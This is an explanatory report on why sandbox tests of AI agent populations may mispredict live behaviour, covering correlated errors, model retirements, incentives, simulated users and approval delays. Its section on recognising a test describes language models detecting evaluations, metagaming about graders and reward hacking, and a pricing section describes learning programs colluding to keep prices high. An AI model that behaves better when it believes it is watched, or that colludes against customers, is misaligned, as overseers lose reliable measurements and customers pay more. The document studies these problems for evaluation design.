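Language models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise failures predicted 2.6%.

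### How similar are different models' errors?

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, across 18,000 missions. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed, which corresponds to ρ = 0.92. Some of this association may come from the handoff, since the receiving agent inherits the other's mistakes. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association significantly, but using one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

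Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that correlations of this kind also depend on how often each agent fails. If one agent fails 10% of the time and another 40%, ρ can't exceed 0.41, even if the better agent fails only when the other does. Replacing one agent with a less reliable model can therefore lower the measured correlation without making the pair safer.

Other studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, which matters when agents follow a majority. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. If this continues, newer models will make live populations less diverse than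 the number of developers suggests.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement on wrong answers in its benchmark. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters in other research. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong at once.

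These correlations limit how much a mix of models can reduce variation in the share of agents that fail. Suppose p = 0.1, the population is large, and ρ is 0.9 between agents on the same model and 0.4 between agents on different models. The standard deviation of the failing share is then 28 percentage points with one model, 24 with two in equal numbers and 22 with four. It can't fall below 19, however many models the operator adds.

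A sandbox of identical agents may overstate how often a mixed live population fails all at once. Anthropic expects live agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### New generations behave differently

Anthropic's experiments also compared generations of its own models. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Larger swarms of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) into the main program. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them.

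Newer models merged most of their pull requests even in large swarms. In the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms, agents did this largely by avoiding each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared work. The games were poor in every case. The effect of swarm size measured with Opus 4.6 would not have held for Opus 4.8, so testing several population sizes is not enough if the model is about to change.

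In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and recorded whether the conflict ended in a truce, ended by force, ended because all but one agent gave up, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended.

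More capable models were not always more cooperative. In some episodes, agents running on Mythos models won by force and only later agreed to a truce. An experimenter who ended these episodes before the truce would have recorded a different outcome.

Models can also improve abruptly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on the other models. Extrapolating from the earlier models would not have predicted that jump.

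Every group in the conflict experiment ran on one model. During an upgrade, however, old and new versions work side by side, and tests of each version alone do not show how they will behave toward each other.

### Better scores can hide worse robustness

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents to see whether a new version with equal or better benchmark scores is at least as resilient as the old one. It used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional office work) and Toolathlon (work across many software tools). Each task had 12 altered variants, in which the request, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions had missing, irrelevant or false information. The losses below are relative to the score on the unaltered tasks.

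| Model | APEX-Agents score | Loss when altered | Toolathlon score | Loss when altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 4.4% | 32 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88 | 46.6% | 28 | 23.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56 | 40.5% | 24 | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72 | 27.4% | 16 | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher than V4-Pro on ordinary office tasks, but on the altered ones it scored 47 and V4-Pro scored 80. On Toolathlon, the two models' scores fell by about the same amount. Upgrading from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 would have improved robustness on one benchmark and reduced it on the other.

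The Toolathlon figures are imprecise because scores of 16 and 24 mean only four and six tasks solved. If GLM-5.2 had solved one fewer ordinary task, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%. The DeepSeek difference on office work is much harder to attribute to chance, since each model's altered score comes from about 300 attempts. Across the ten models tested, more capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

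Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs across 13 tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task after succeeding at the original. The most common first error, in 13 of the runs, was accepting a false value and carrying it through to the final output. In a population of agents, another agent could receive that output as input.

### How an estimate expires

If a random 20% of agents change version each month, the share still running the tested version after t months is 0.8^t. That is 51% after three months and 26% after six.

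How much this matters depends on the new version. Suppose the tested version has β = 0.8 and its replacement has β = 1.1. If agents respond equally to both versions, the averaging rule for the two-option model gives these results:

| Months since the test | Agents on the tested version | Average β | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.86 | 7 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.91 | 11 |
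| 3 | 51% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.98 | 44 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.002 | Never returns |

After two months, most agents still run the tested version, but the estimate is already off by more than a factor of two. If the replacement's β were also 0.8, the estimate would stay valid indefinitely in this model.

Real changeovers are often more abrupt, because a provider switches off a model on a particular day. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. However, its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to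 14 January 2027.

Some model changes happen without any action by the operator. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* says that requests to several retired models now go automatically to newer ones, mostly Grok 4.3. The operator's code keeps working and gives no sign that the agents have changed. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* gives no shutdown date for Gemini 3 Flash but says that previews get at least two weeks' notice.

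Emergence World, published in May 2026, shows how quickly this affects research:

| Model in Emergence World | Availability |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Retired on 15 May 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | Shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Available until at least 17 February 2027 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No shutdown date given in the forum reply |

Nobody can now repeat the mixed world with its original four models through the providers' ordinary services. An operator that uses models with public weights can keep its own agents on the same version for as long as it likes, but other owners may still upgrade theirs.

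### When to measure again

Testing when something changes that could alter the agents' behaviour makes more sense than testing on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, which would miss a switch made the day after a test. An announced model retirement is the clearest case, and 60 days is usually long enough to test the replacement before it goes live. The test should include populations that mix the old and new versions in several proportions, because the live population will pass through such mixes unless every agent switches at once. Randomizing the mix in the sandbox is one way to cover them.

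An operator can also work out in advance how large a change the estimate can tolerate. If the tested version has conformity strength β_old, the replacement has β_new, and the population meets its recovery requirement only while the average is below β_max, the requirement fails once the share of upgraded agents exceeds

(β_max − β_old)/(β_new − β_old).

If the time limit requires β below 0.885, as in the earlier example, and the two versions have β values of 0.8 and 1.1, the population reaches the limit when 28% of it runs the version at 1.1. At a turnover of 20% a month, it would pass that point in the second month, long before an even split stopped recovering altogether.

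An experimenter can measure β_new without a population by showing single agents lists of opinions, as before. If every other agent on the list backs A, the two-option model predicts that an agent chooses A 83% of the time for β = 0.8 and 90% for β = 1.1. About 400 decisions from each version give roughly an 80% chance of detecting this difference. An operator could repeat this check every day to catch silent redirects. But a version can pass it and still respond differently to false tool descriptions or to another model's messages, so the daily check should also include a few altered tasks like those in AgentPerturb.

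Other changes can matter as much as a new model version. Vaid's results suggest testing again whenever someone edits the instructions about what work is accepted or gives agents a new shared record. Another reason to retest is that agents from another owner have joined, even if the operator's own agents are unchanged. The operator may not know which models the new agents run on, but it can log how often its own agents adopt their suggestions and compare that with how often they adopted such suggestions in the sandbox.

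## Real incentives and agents that recognise a test

Agents in a sandbox usually play for points, even when their number and model versions match those of the live deployment. The deployment may still differ in the size of the stakes, the structure of the incentives (what an agent gains or loses by each choice, now and later), and whether the agents think they are in a test. Switching from points to real money often changes all three at once, so a researcher who sees behaviour change can't easily tell why.

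### A longer future can stabilise cooperation

Suppose two trading agents decide in each round whether to deliver what they promised (cooperate) or cheat (defect). Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. But suppose the two meet again after each round with probability δ, and both retaliate permanently, which means that they cooperate until someone defects and defect ever after. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

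3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold at 0.5, but changing δ can change which choice pays more. In a short sandbox with δ = 0.4, a relationship lasts 1.7 rounds on average, and cheating is worth 5.7 compared with 5 for cooperating. In a live deployment with δ = 0.95, it lasts 20 rounds on average, and cheating is worth 24 compared with 60 for cooperating. Agents that weigh the future this way would cheat in the sandbox and cooperate live, so the live population would be more stable than its sandbox. A sandbox that announces its last round gives agents even less reason to cooperate, because they have no future to protect in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

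Permanent retaliation deters cheating, but one lost delivery message would end cooperation for good. To recover from such a mistake, the agents need a punishment that ends. If both defect for k rounds after any defection and then cooperate again, a cheater gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment. The punishment deters cheating if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

| Rounds of punishment | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
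|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

Agents can forgive after two rounds at δ = 0.95, but need at least three at δ = 0.55. A longer future can therefore speed up recovery as well as make cooperation possible. Language-model agents may not calculate like this, since training may have made them cooperative regardless of δ. An experimenter should vary δ in the sandbox to see whether their behaviour changes.

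### When the size of the stakes matters

The size of the stakes cancels out only if everything that influences the choice grows in proportion to them. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) describe a person's choice as a balance between wealth and a moral cost or benefit. Suppose a player's aversion to cheating is worth 3 points and doesn't grow with the stakes. In a single round against a cooperator, cheating gains 2 points, so the player doesn't cheat. If the payoffs are ten times larger, cheating gains 20 points, so the player does.

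The evidence on whether larger stakes change people's behaviour is mixed. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Levitt and List cite a study in which raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%. They also cite one that found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

A language-model agent doesn't keep the money it earns. The probabilities of its next choice depend on the model and its inputs, so if the sandbox and the live deployment provide identical inputs, the amount of real money at risk doesn't affect them. Real money can still change the inputs, for example through larger sums in the prompt or angrier messages from customers. An owner who loses money may also rewrite the prompt or switch to another model.

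### Behaviour that adapts to the policy

The economist Robert Lucas described a general version of this problem in 1976. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies from relationships they had estimated under old ones. Lucas argued that people had adapted their behaviour to the old policies, so a new policy could change the relationships the forecasts relied on. The usual example is the Phillips curve. If a government tries to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the gain in employment disappears.

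Something similar could happen to a forecast about agents. Suppose that in the sandbox, there is a 50% chance each round that some agent checks and corrects a false price. The operator then adds a filter that blocks 80% of false prices before anyone sees them. Checking costs money, so the agents' owners respond by cutting it back until the chance of a correction falls to 10% per round.

| | Share of false prices still uncorrected after five rounds |
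|---|---|
| No filter | 3.1% |
| Filter, if checking stays the same | 0.6% |
| Filter, after owners cut back on checking | 11.8% |

The sandbox correctly measured how often agents checked prices, but the forecast of 0.6% is about 20 times too low. The filter has made the population less resilient. An experimenter could anticipate this by installing the filter in the sandbox and letting the owners, or a program that cuts costs as they would, adjust the agents before the shock.

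### The dispute over laboratory experiments

Levitt and List, who compare their argument to Lucas's, name five influences that can differ between the laboratory and the outside world: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, context, the selection of participants, and stakes. Their best example, List's study of sports-card dealers, separates scrutiny from incentives. Dealers can often pass off a slightly damaged card on an inexperienced buyer. In the laboratory, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. Higher offers there brought little or no improvement in quality, unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. Much of the dealers' apparent fairness had depended on being watched, though the prospect of future business could partly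 replace that scrutiny.

Selection may also have played a part. Some dealers declined to join the laboratory experiment, and List later observed them at the show without their knowledge. These dealers treated buyers less generously than the volunteers did, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The same bias could affect a sandbox that relies on companies to volunteer their agents.

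*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) describes a 2010 reply by Colin Camerer, another economist. He argued that the five influences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that there was no evidence against experiments designed to mirror a particular setting. He also considered external validity irrelevant for experiments that seek general principles, but crucial for those that inform policy. A resilience forecast is meant to inform a decision about a particular deployment, so it needs external validity. Camerer's argument about mirroring supports sandbox tests, because a sandbox can run the same programs as the live deployment, whereas a laboratory usually has to replace traders with students.

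Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute disappears if experiments only have to get the direction of an effect right. They write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), where the X's are all its causes. The size of X₁'s effect carries over to a new setting only if the effect is linear and independent of the other causes. The direction carries over as long as Y moves consistently one way with X₁ and the other causes don't reverse it. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, largely agree. They say the original criticism concerned precise estimates and that laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect.

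In the filter example, even the predicted direction can be wrong. The filter reduces lasting errors if owners keep checking as much as before, but increases them once owners check less. Predicted directions are therefore most reliable when nobody has a reason to adapt to the change.

Effect sizes need wider error margins than a single experiment provides. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites an analysis of 86 meta-scientific studies in which allowing for differences in populations, experimental designs and methods of analysis roughly doubled the standard errors. Repeated runs of one sandbox do not show this uncertainty, because they all share a design.

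### Price-setting algorithms in simulation and at the pump

Algorithms that set prices offer a rare comparison between simulated agents and a real market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round. Future profits were multiplied by 0.95 for each round of delay, equivalent to δ = 0.95 in the repeated game. Over 1,000 sessions, average profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although the programs were not told to collude and could not communicate.

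The researchers then in effect tested resilience by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old, high prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run pattern from every possible pair of starting prices. The high prices, which harmed customers, were thus very resilient.

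They also varied δ, the weight given to future profits. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and about 12% could have come from the limited choice of prices alone. In theory, permanent retaliation can sustain monopoly prices down to a δ of about 0.4, but profits began to fall while δ was still well above that. An experimenter can therefore use payoffs to calculate where cooperation becomes possible, but real learners may need more favourable conditions.

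*Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, though their prices began to rise much earlier.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that do well might be more likely to buy the software. To reduce this bias, they used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself adopted.

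Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), give the main figures in an article of the same title. Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. According to Assad and colleagues, margins didn't rise where only some stations had adopted, or at stations without local competitors. An earlier working paper by Assad had estimated increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets. The estimates changed considerably between versions, but in both the increase was larger in these small markets than overall.

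The field data support the simulations on the direction of the effect and on part of the mechanism. Margins rose only where competing stations all appeared to use the software, and in those markets a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut at once with its own. The data don't confirm the size of the effect or the recovery time. A 40% rise in margins isn't comparable with profits 85% of the way to the monopoly level, and nobody forced a station to cut its price and timed how long prices took to recover. The data also don't establish that the software used Q-learning. Clark and Ershov note that competing stations may have bought the same product, whose supplier could then coordinate their prices, and the simulations include no such supplier.

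### Recognising a test

Like the card dealers, who knew when they were in a laboratory, language models can often distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

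These scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. A sandbox that fills its history with messages from a different model may therefore look more or less like a test for reasons unrelated to its design.

Spotting a test when asked also differs from thinking of it unprompted and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reached a similar result and warned that models may easily identify current tests of deception as artificial. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work with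 OpenAI, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

The resulting error in a sandbox estimate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a be the share of runs that agents take for a test, with recovery rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the others. If the sandbox and the live deployment differ only in this share, then

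sandbox recovery − live recovery = (a_sandbox − a_live)(r₁ − r₀).

Suppose agents recover in 95% of the runs they take for a test and 75% of the runs they don't. If they recognise 99% of sandbox runs as tests and mistake 5% of live runs for tests, they recover in 94.8% of sandbox runs but only 76% of live ones. This gap disappears if agents behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, however good they are at recognising tests. The sandbox estimate can also be too low, since an agent that expects no consequences in a simulation may behave worse there.

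### Tests built from live traffic

Building a test from real conversations can make it harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this by replaying an earlier model's traffic. They generated replies with GPT-5.2 in real traffic, simulated deployment and traditional tests, and measured its awareness of being tested in three ways. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

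| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The judges mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Resilience tests may also contain clues, such as a shock that arrives in the same round every time. Experimenters can remove some of these clues by copying the wording and timing of real faults.

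Replayed traffic also gave better predictions than tests made from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the tests made from difficult prompts predicted it in 7. But the 21-fold underestimate of one kind of reward hacking occurred even though the simulation looked no more like a test to the models than real traffic did. Preventing models from recognising a test removes one source of error, but the simulated tools still have to behave like the real ones.

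Williams and colleagues worked on that problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used coding agents. A language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked to identify the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

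An experimenter who exposes copies of live agents to a shock could use the same kind of simulator in place of the tools. But the original log is most useful while the copies behave roughly as the live agents did, and a shock is meant to change their behaviour. The experimenter could check the simulation by replaying a real fault, because the log then also records how the tools responded and how long the live population took to recover.

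## Human participants

Most of the populations described so far contained only software, but live populations usually also include people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface, and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. A Claude model judged human involvement from limited information, so the figure is approximate.

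People play at least four roles, and one person may play several of them.

| Role | Effect on recovery | Usual treatment in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets goals, supplies missing facts and complains about mistakes | A language model plays the user |
| Approver | Allows or blocks an agent's proposed action, often after a wait | Absent, or an automatic reviewer |
| Competitor | Trades against the agents and exploits their mistakes | Absent, or another agent |
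| Intervener | Stops, corrects or restarts agents after a failure | Absent |

An AI reviewer played the approver in Vaid's coding teams, and the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues competed only with each other. People can also influence agents without being approvers or competitors, as they do on Moltbook.

### People and GPT-4 agents under the same shocks

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents played the same game. Each player tries to pick as many apples as possible from six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain on the tree. If someone takes the last apple, the tree disappears for good.

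Every game included a bot that harvested greedily throughout. The researchers also removed apples suddenly once, twice or three times per game. Each removal took every apple on a tree with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but spared trees with only one apple left. These combinations gave nine scenarios, which the groups played in order of difficulty, with or without messages. People sent ten-second voice messages, and agents wrote messages of up to 50 words.

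The resilience score comes from *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024). It combines four indicators: the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players eat, and how long they wait between apples. For each indicator, the researchers divide the value in the disturbed game by a baseline value without shocks. Suppose the shock comes at time t_d, the indicator is at its worst at t_f, and the game ends at t_r. If F is the average ratio during the decline and R is the average ratio afterwards, the score is

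ρ = [t_d + F(t_f − t_d) + R(t_r − t_f)] / t_r.

The paper defines F and R as integrals, but they must be averages for a run that matches the baseline to score 1, as intended. In a 250-step game with a shock at step 50 and a low point at step 100, the score is 0.90 if F = 0.8 and R = 0.9. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators' scores, which gives extra weight to the worst one. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 give an overall score of 0.57, whereas their ordinary average is 0.81.

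People scored higher than the agents overall, and their scores stayed high even under the harshest shocks. Messages helped them only slightly. Without messages, the agents' scores fell sharply as the shocks became more severe. With messages, they did better but still scored poorly when removals were both frequent and large. People and agents ate at about the same rate, but people tended to leave the last apple while agents tended to take it, which the researchers suggest explains the difference in scores.

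The agents usually used up all the apples before the end, so only people played a version that lasted four times as long, with slower regrowth. When people could send messages, they scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios, and about 60% of the trees survived.

The comparison is weaker evidence about recovery than it appears. The original method compared each system with its own undisturbed behaviour, but Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used one baseline for all four groups. A group that always leaves more apples on the trees therefore scores higher, even if a shock hurts it just as much. The baseline is based on five episodes per group, and the main text does not give the number of participants. GPT-4 was already an old model in 2025, so current agents may do better. No group mixed people with language-model agents, so the results do not show how each would respond to the other.

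### Simulated people and real ones

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so experimenters often use a language model to simulate them. For sandbox results to predict live resilience, the simulated people would have to match real people in their average behaviour, how much individuals vary, and how they react to others. Four studies tested this.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used 11 models to repeat nine experiments on business decisions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User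 Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared results from 12 models with those of 15 studies of people.

| Study | Average | Spread | Reaction to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Agents usually succeeded too often | Too uniform in style | Too cooperative, with fewer accusations |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Close overall, but wrong at several levels of difficulty | Missed differences between groups of people | Caused fewer of the failures than real customers did |
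| Zhang and colleagues | Direction of effects usually right | Often too narrow | Poor, especially in groups of four |
| Li and colleagues | Direction often right, size often wrong | Often too narrow | Hardly tested, because each simulated person answered alone |

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering information and putting up with mistakes. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, their agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

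An average can also be accurate when the results for individual tasks are not. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With American participants it averaged 45.2%. Yet the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this discrepancy may come from choosing the tasks based on only five simulated runs of each. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

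Models in the security and privacy study averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, but in the tests of behaviour a simulation that showed no effect would score 50. Larger models did not reliably score higher, as GPT-4.1 scored about 10 points lower than its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini.

Variation among people matters for resilience because a few unusual individuals can start or stop a cascade, as in Granovetter's threshold model. In four of the business experiments, more than 70% of the error in a strong model's answers came from too little or too much variation. When Li and colleagues asked simulated people whether they shredded personal documents, one way of describing the characters led 754 out of 759 to give the most extreme answer. Seshadri and colleagues found that their agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American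 Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer can't represent both groups.

The models were worst at reproducing how people react to others. In one of the business experiments, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. If some customers know whether the product is good, a short wait suggests that they declined to buy it, and a long wait suggests that they bought it. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait correctly fell from 100% to 11.7%, but it did not treat a long wait as a good sign. In the same situation, DeepSeek's purchases at a three-week wait correctly rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but it kept buying at the shortest wait. None of the 11 models reproduced both reactions.

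Simulated groups also seem to argue too little. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues simulated teams in 96 settings and found that disagreement and tension were rare, even in negotiations (*Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, 2026). They had no human teams for comparison, so the size of the error is unknown.

Changing the prompts has not reliably solved these problems. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. New prompts changed these figures, but a classifier could still easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. Seshadri and colleagues did reduce the error for some groups by asking simulated customers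 to be less polite.

Simulated users may behave unrealistically without this showing in the agent's success rate. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gave a phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed a step the task was meant to test. The most common failure of this kind barely affected the agent's score.

The people in the customer-service studies were also playing a role, following written instructions with none of their own money at stake. Real customers may be less patient. Simulated users could make recovery look too easy by working around an agent's mistakes, or too hard, because live users might complain and get the mistakes corrected.

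### When approval comes too late

One of the business experiments that most models failed to reproduce was a game about a supply chain of four firms, with delays in orders and deliveries. People's orders swing widely in this game, but sharing stock levels reduces the swings. Only two of the 11 models reproduced that reduction. Waiting for human approval can cause similar swings in an agent population.

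Suppose x is how far a price is above its correct level. Agents keep proposing corrections in proportion to the error they see, with strength k, but each correction takes effect only after an approval delay τ. Then

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

At the threshold, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, so x = cos(ωt). The left side is then −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). These are equal when ω = k and ωτ = π/2, because a cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine. The threshold is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57, and the price recovers only if kτ is below it.

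With k = 0.5 per minute, the model gives these results:

| Approval delay | kτ | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Falls to 37% in 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0.5 | Falls to 37% in 2.3 minutes, then overshoots by about 4% |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 | Swings back and forth, and takes about 90 minutes to shrink to 37% |
| 10 minutes | 5 | Swings grow, each roughly four times as large as the last |

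With a ten-minute approval delay, a price that starts $1 too high stays there for ten minutes, and then corrections fix it within two minutes. But agents had been requesting corrections the whole time, and the approver keeps releasing them, so the price is $4 too low twenty minutes after the shock. Drivers who react late to the car ahead can cause traffic jams in a similar way.

A sandbox with instant approval would give a return time of two minutes and no warning of these swings. The operator could prevent them by weakening the corrections, since k = 0.1 lowers kτ to 1. An approver who checks the current price and rejects outdated corrections would also help. The model assumes nobody does this, and it leaves out any price limits that would eventually stop the swings from growing.

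The delay may also depend on the number of agents. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about an automatic alternative to manual approval, notes that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Suppose an approver needs 30 seconds per request and each agent makes ten requests an hour. The approver can handle 120 requests an hour, enough for ten agents. Twenty agents make 200, so after an hour 80 requests are waiting and a new one would wait about 40 minutes. This delay would not appear in a ten-agent sandbox, even with a real approver.

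### When people stop a failure

People can also make a population more resilient. They may notice a fault that no automatic check looks for, or stop the agents before an error spreads. When people interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, their most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people correct agents, but they don't measure how often people prevent a larger failure.

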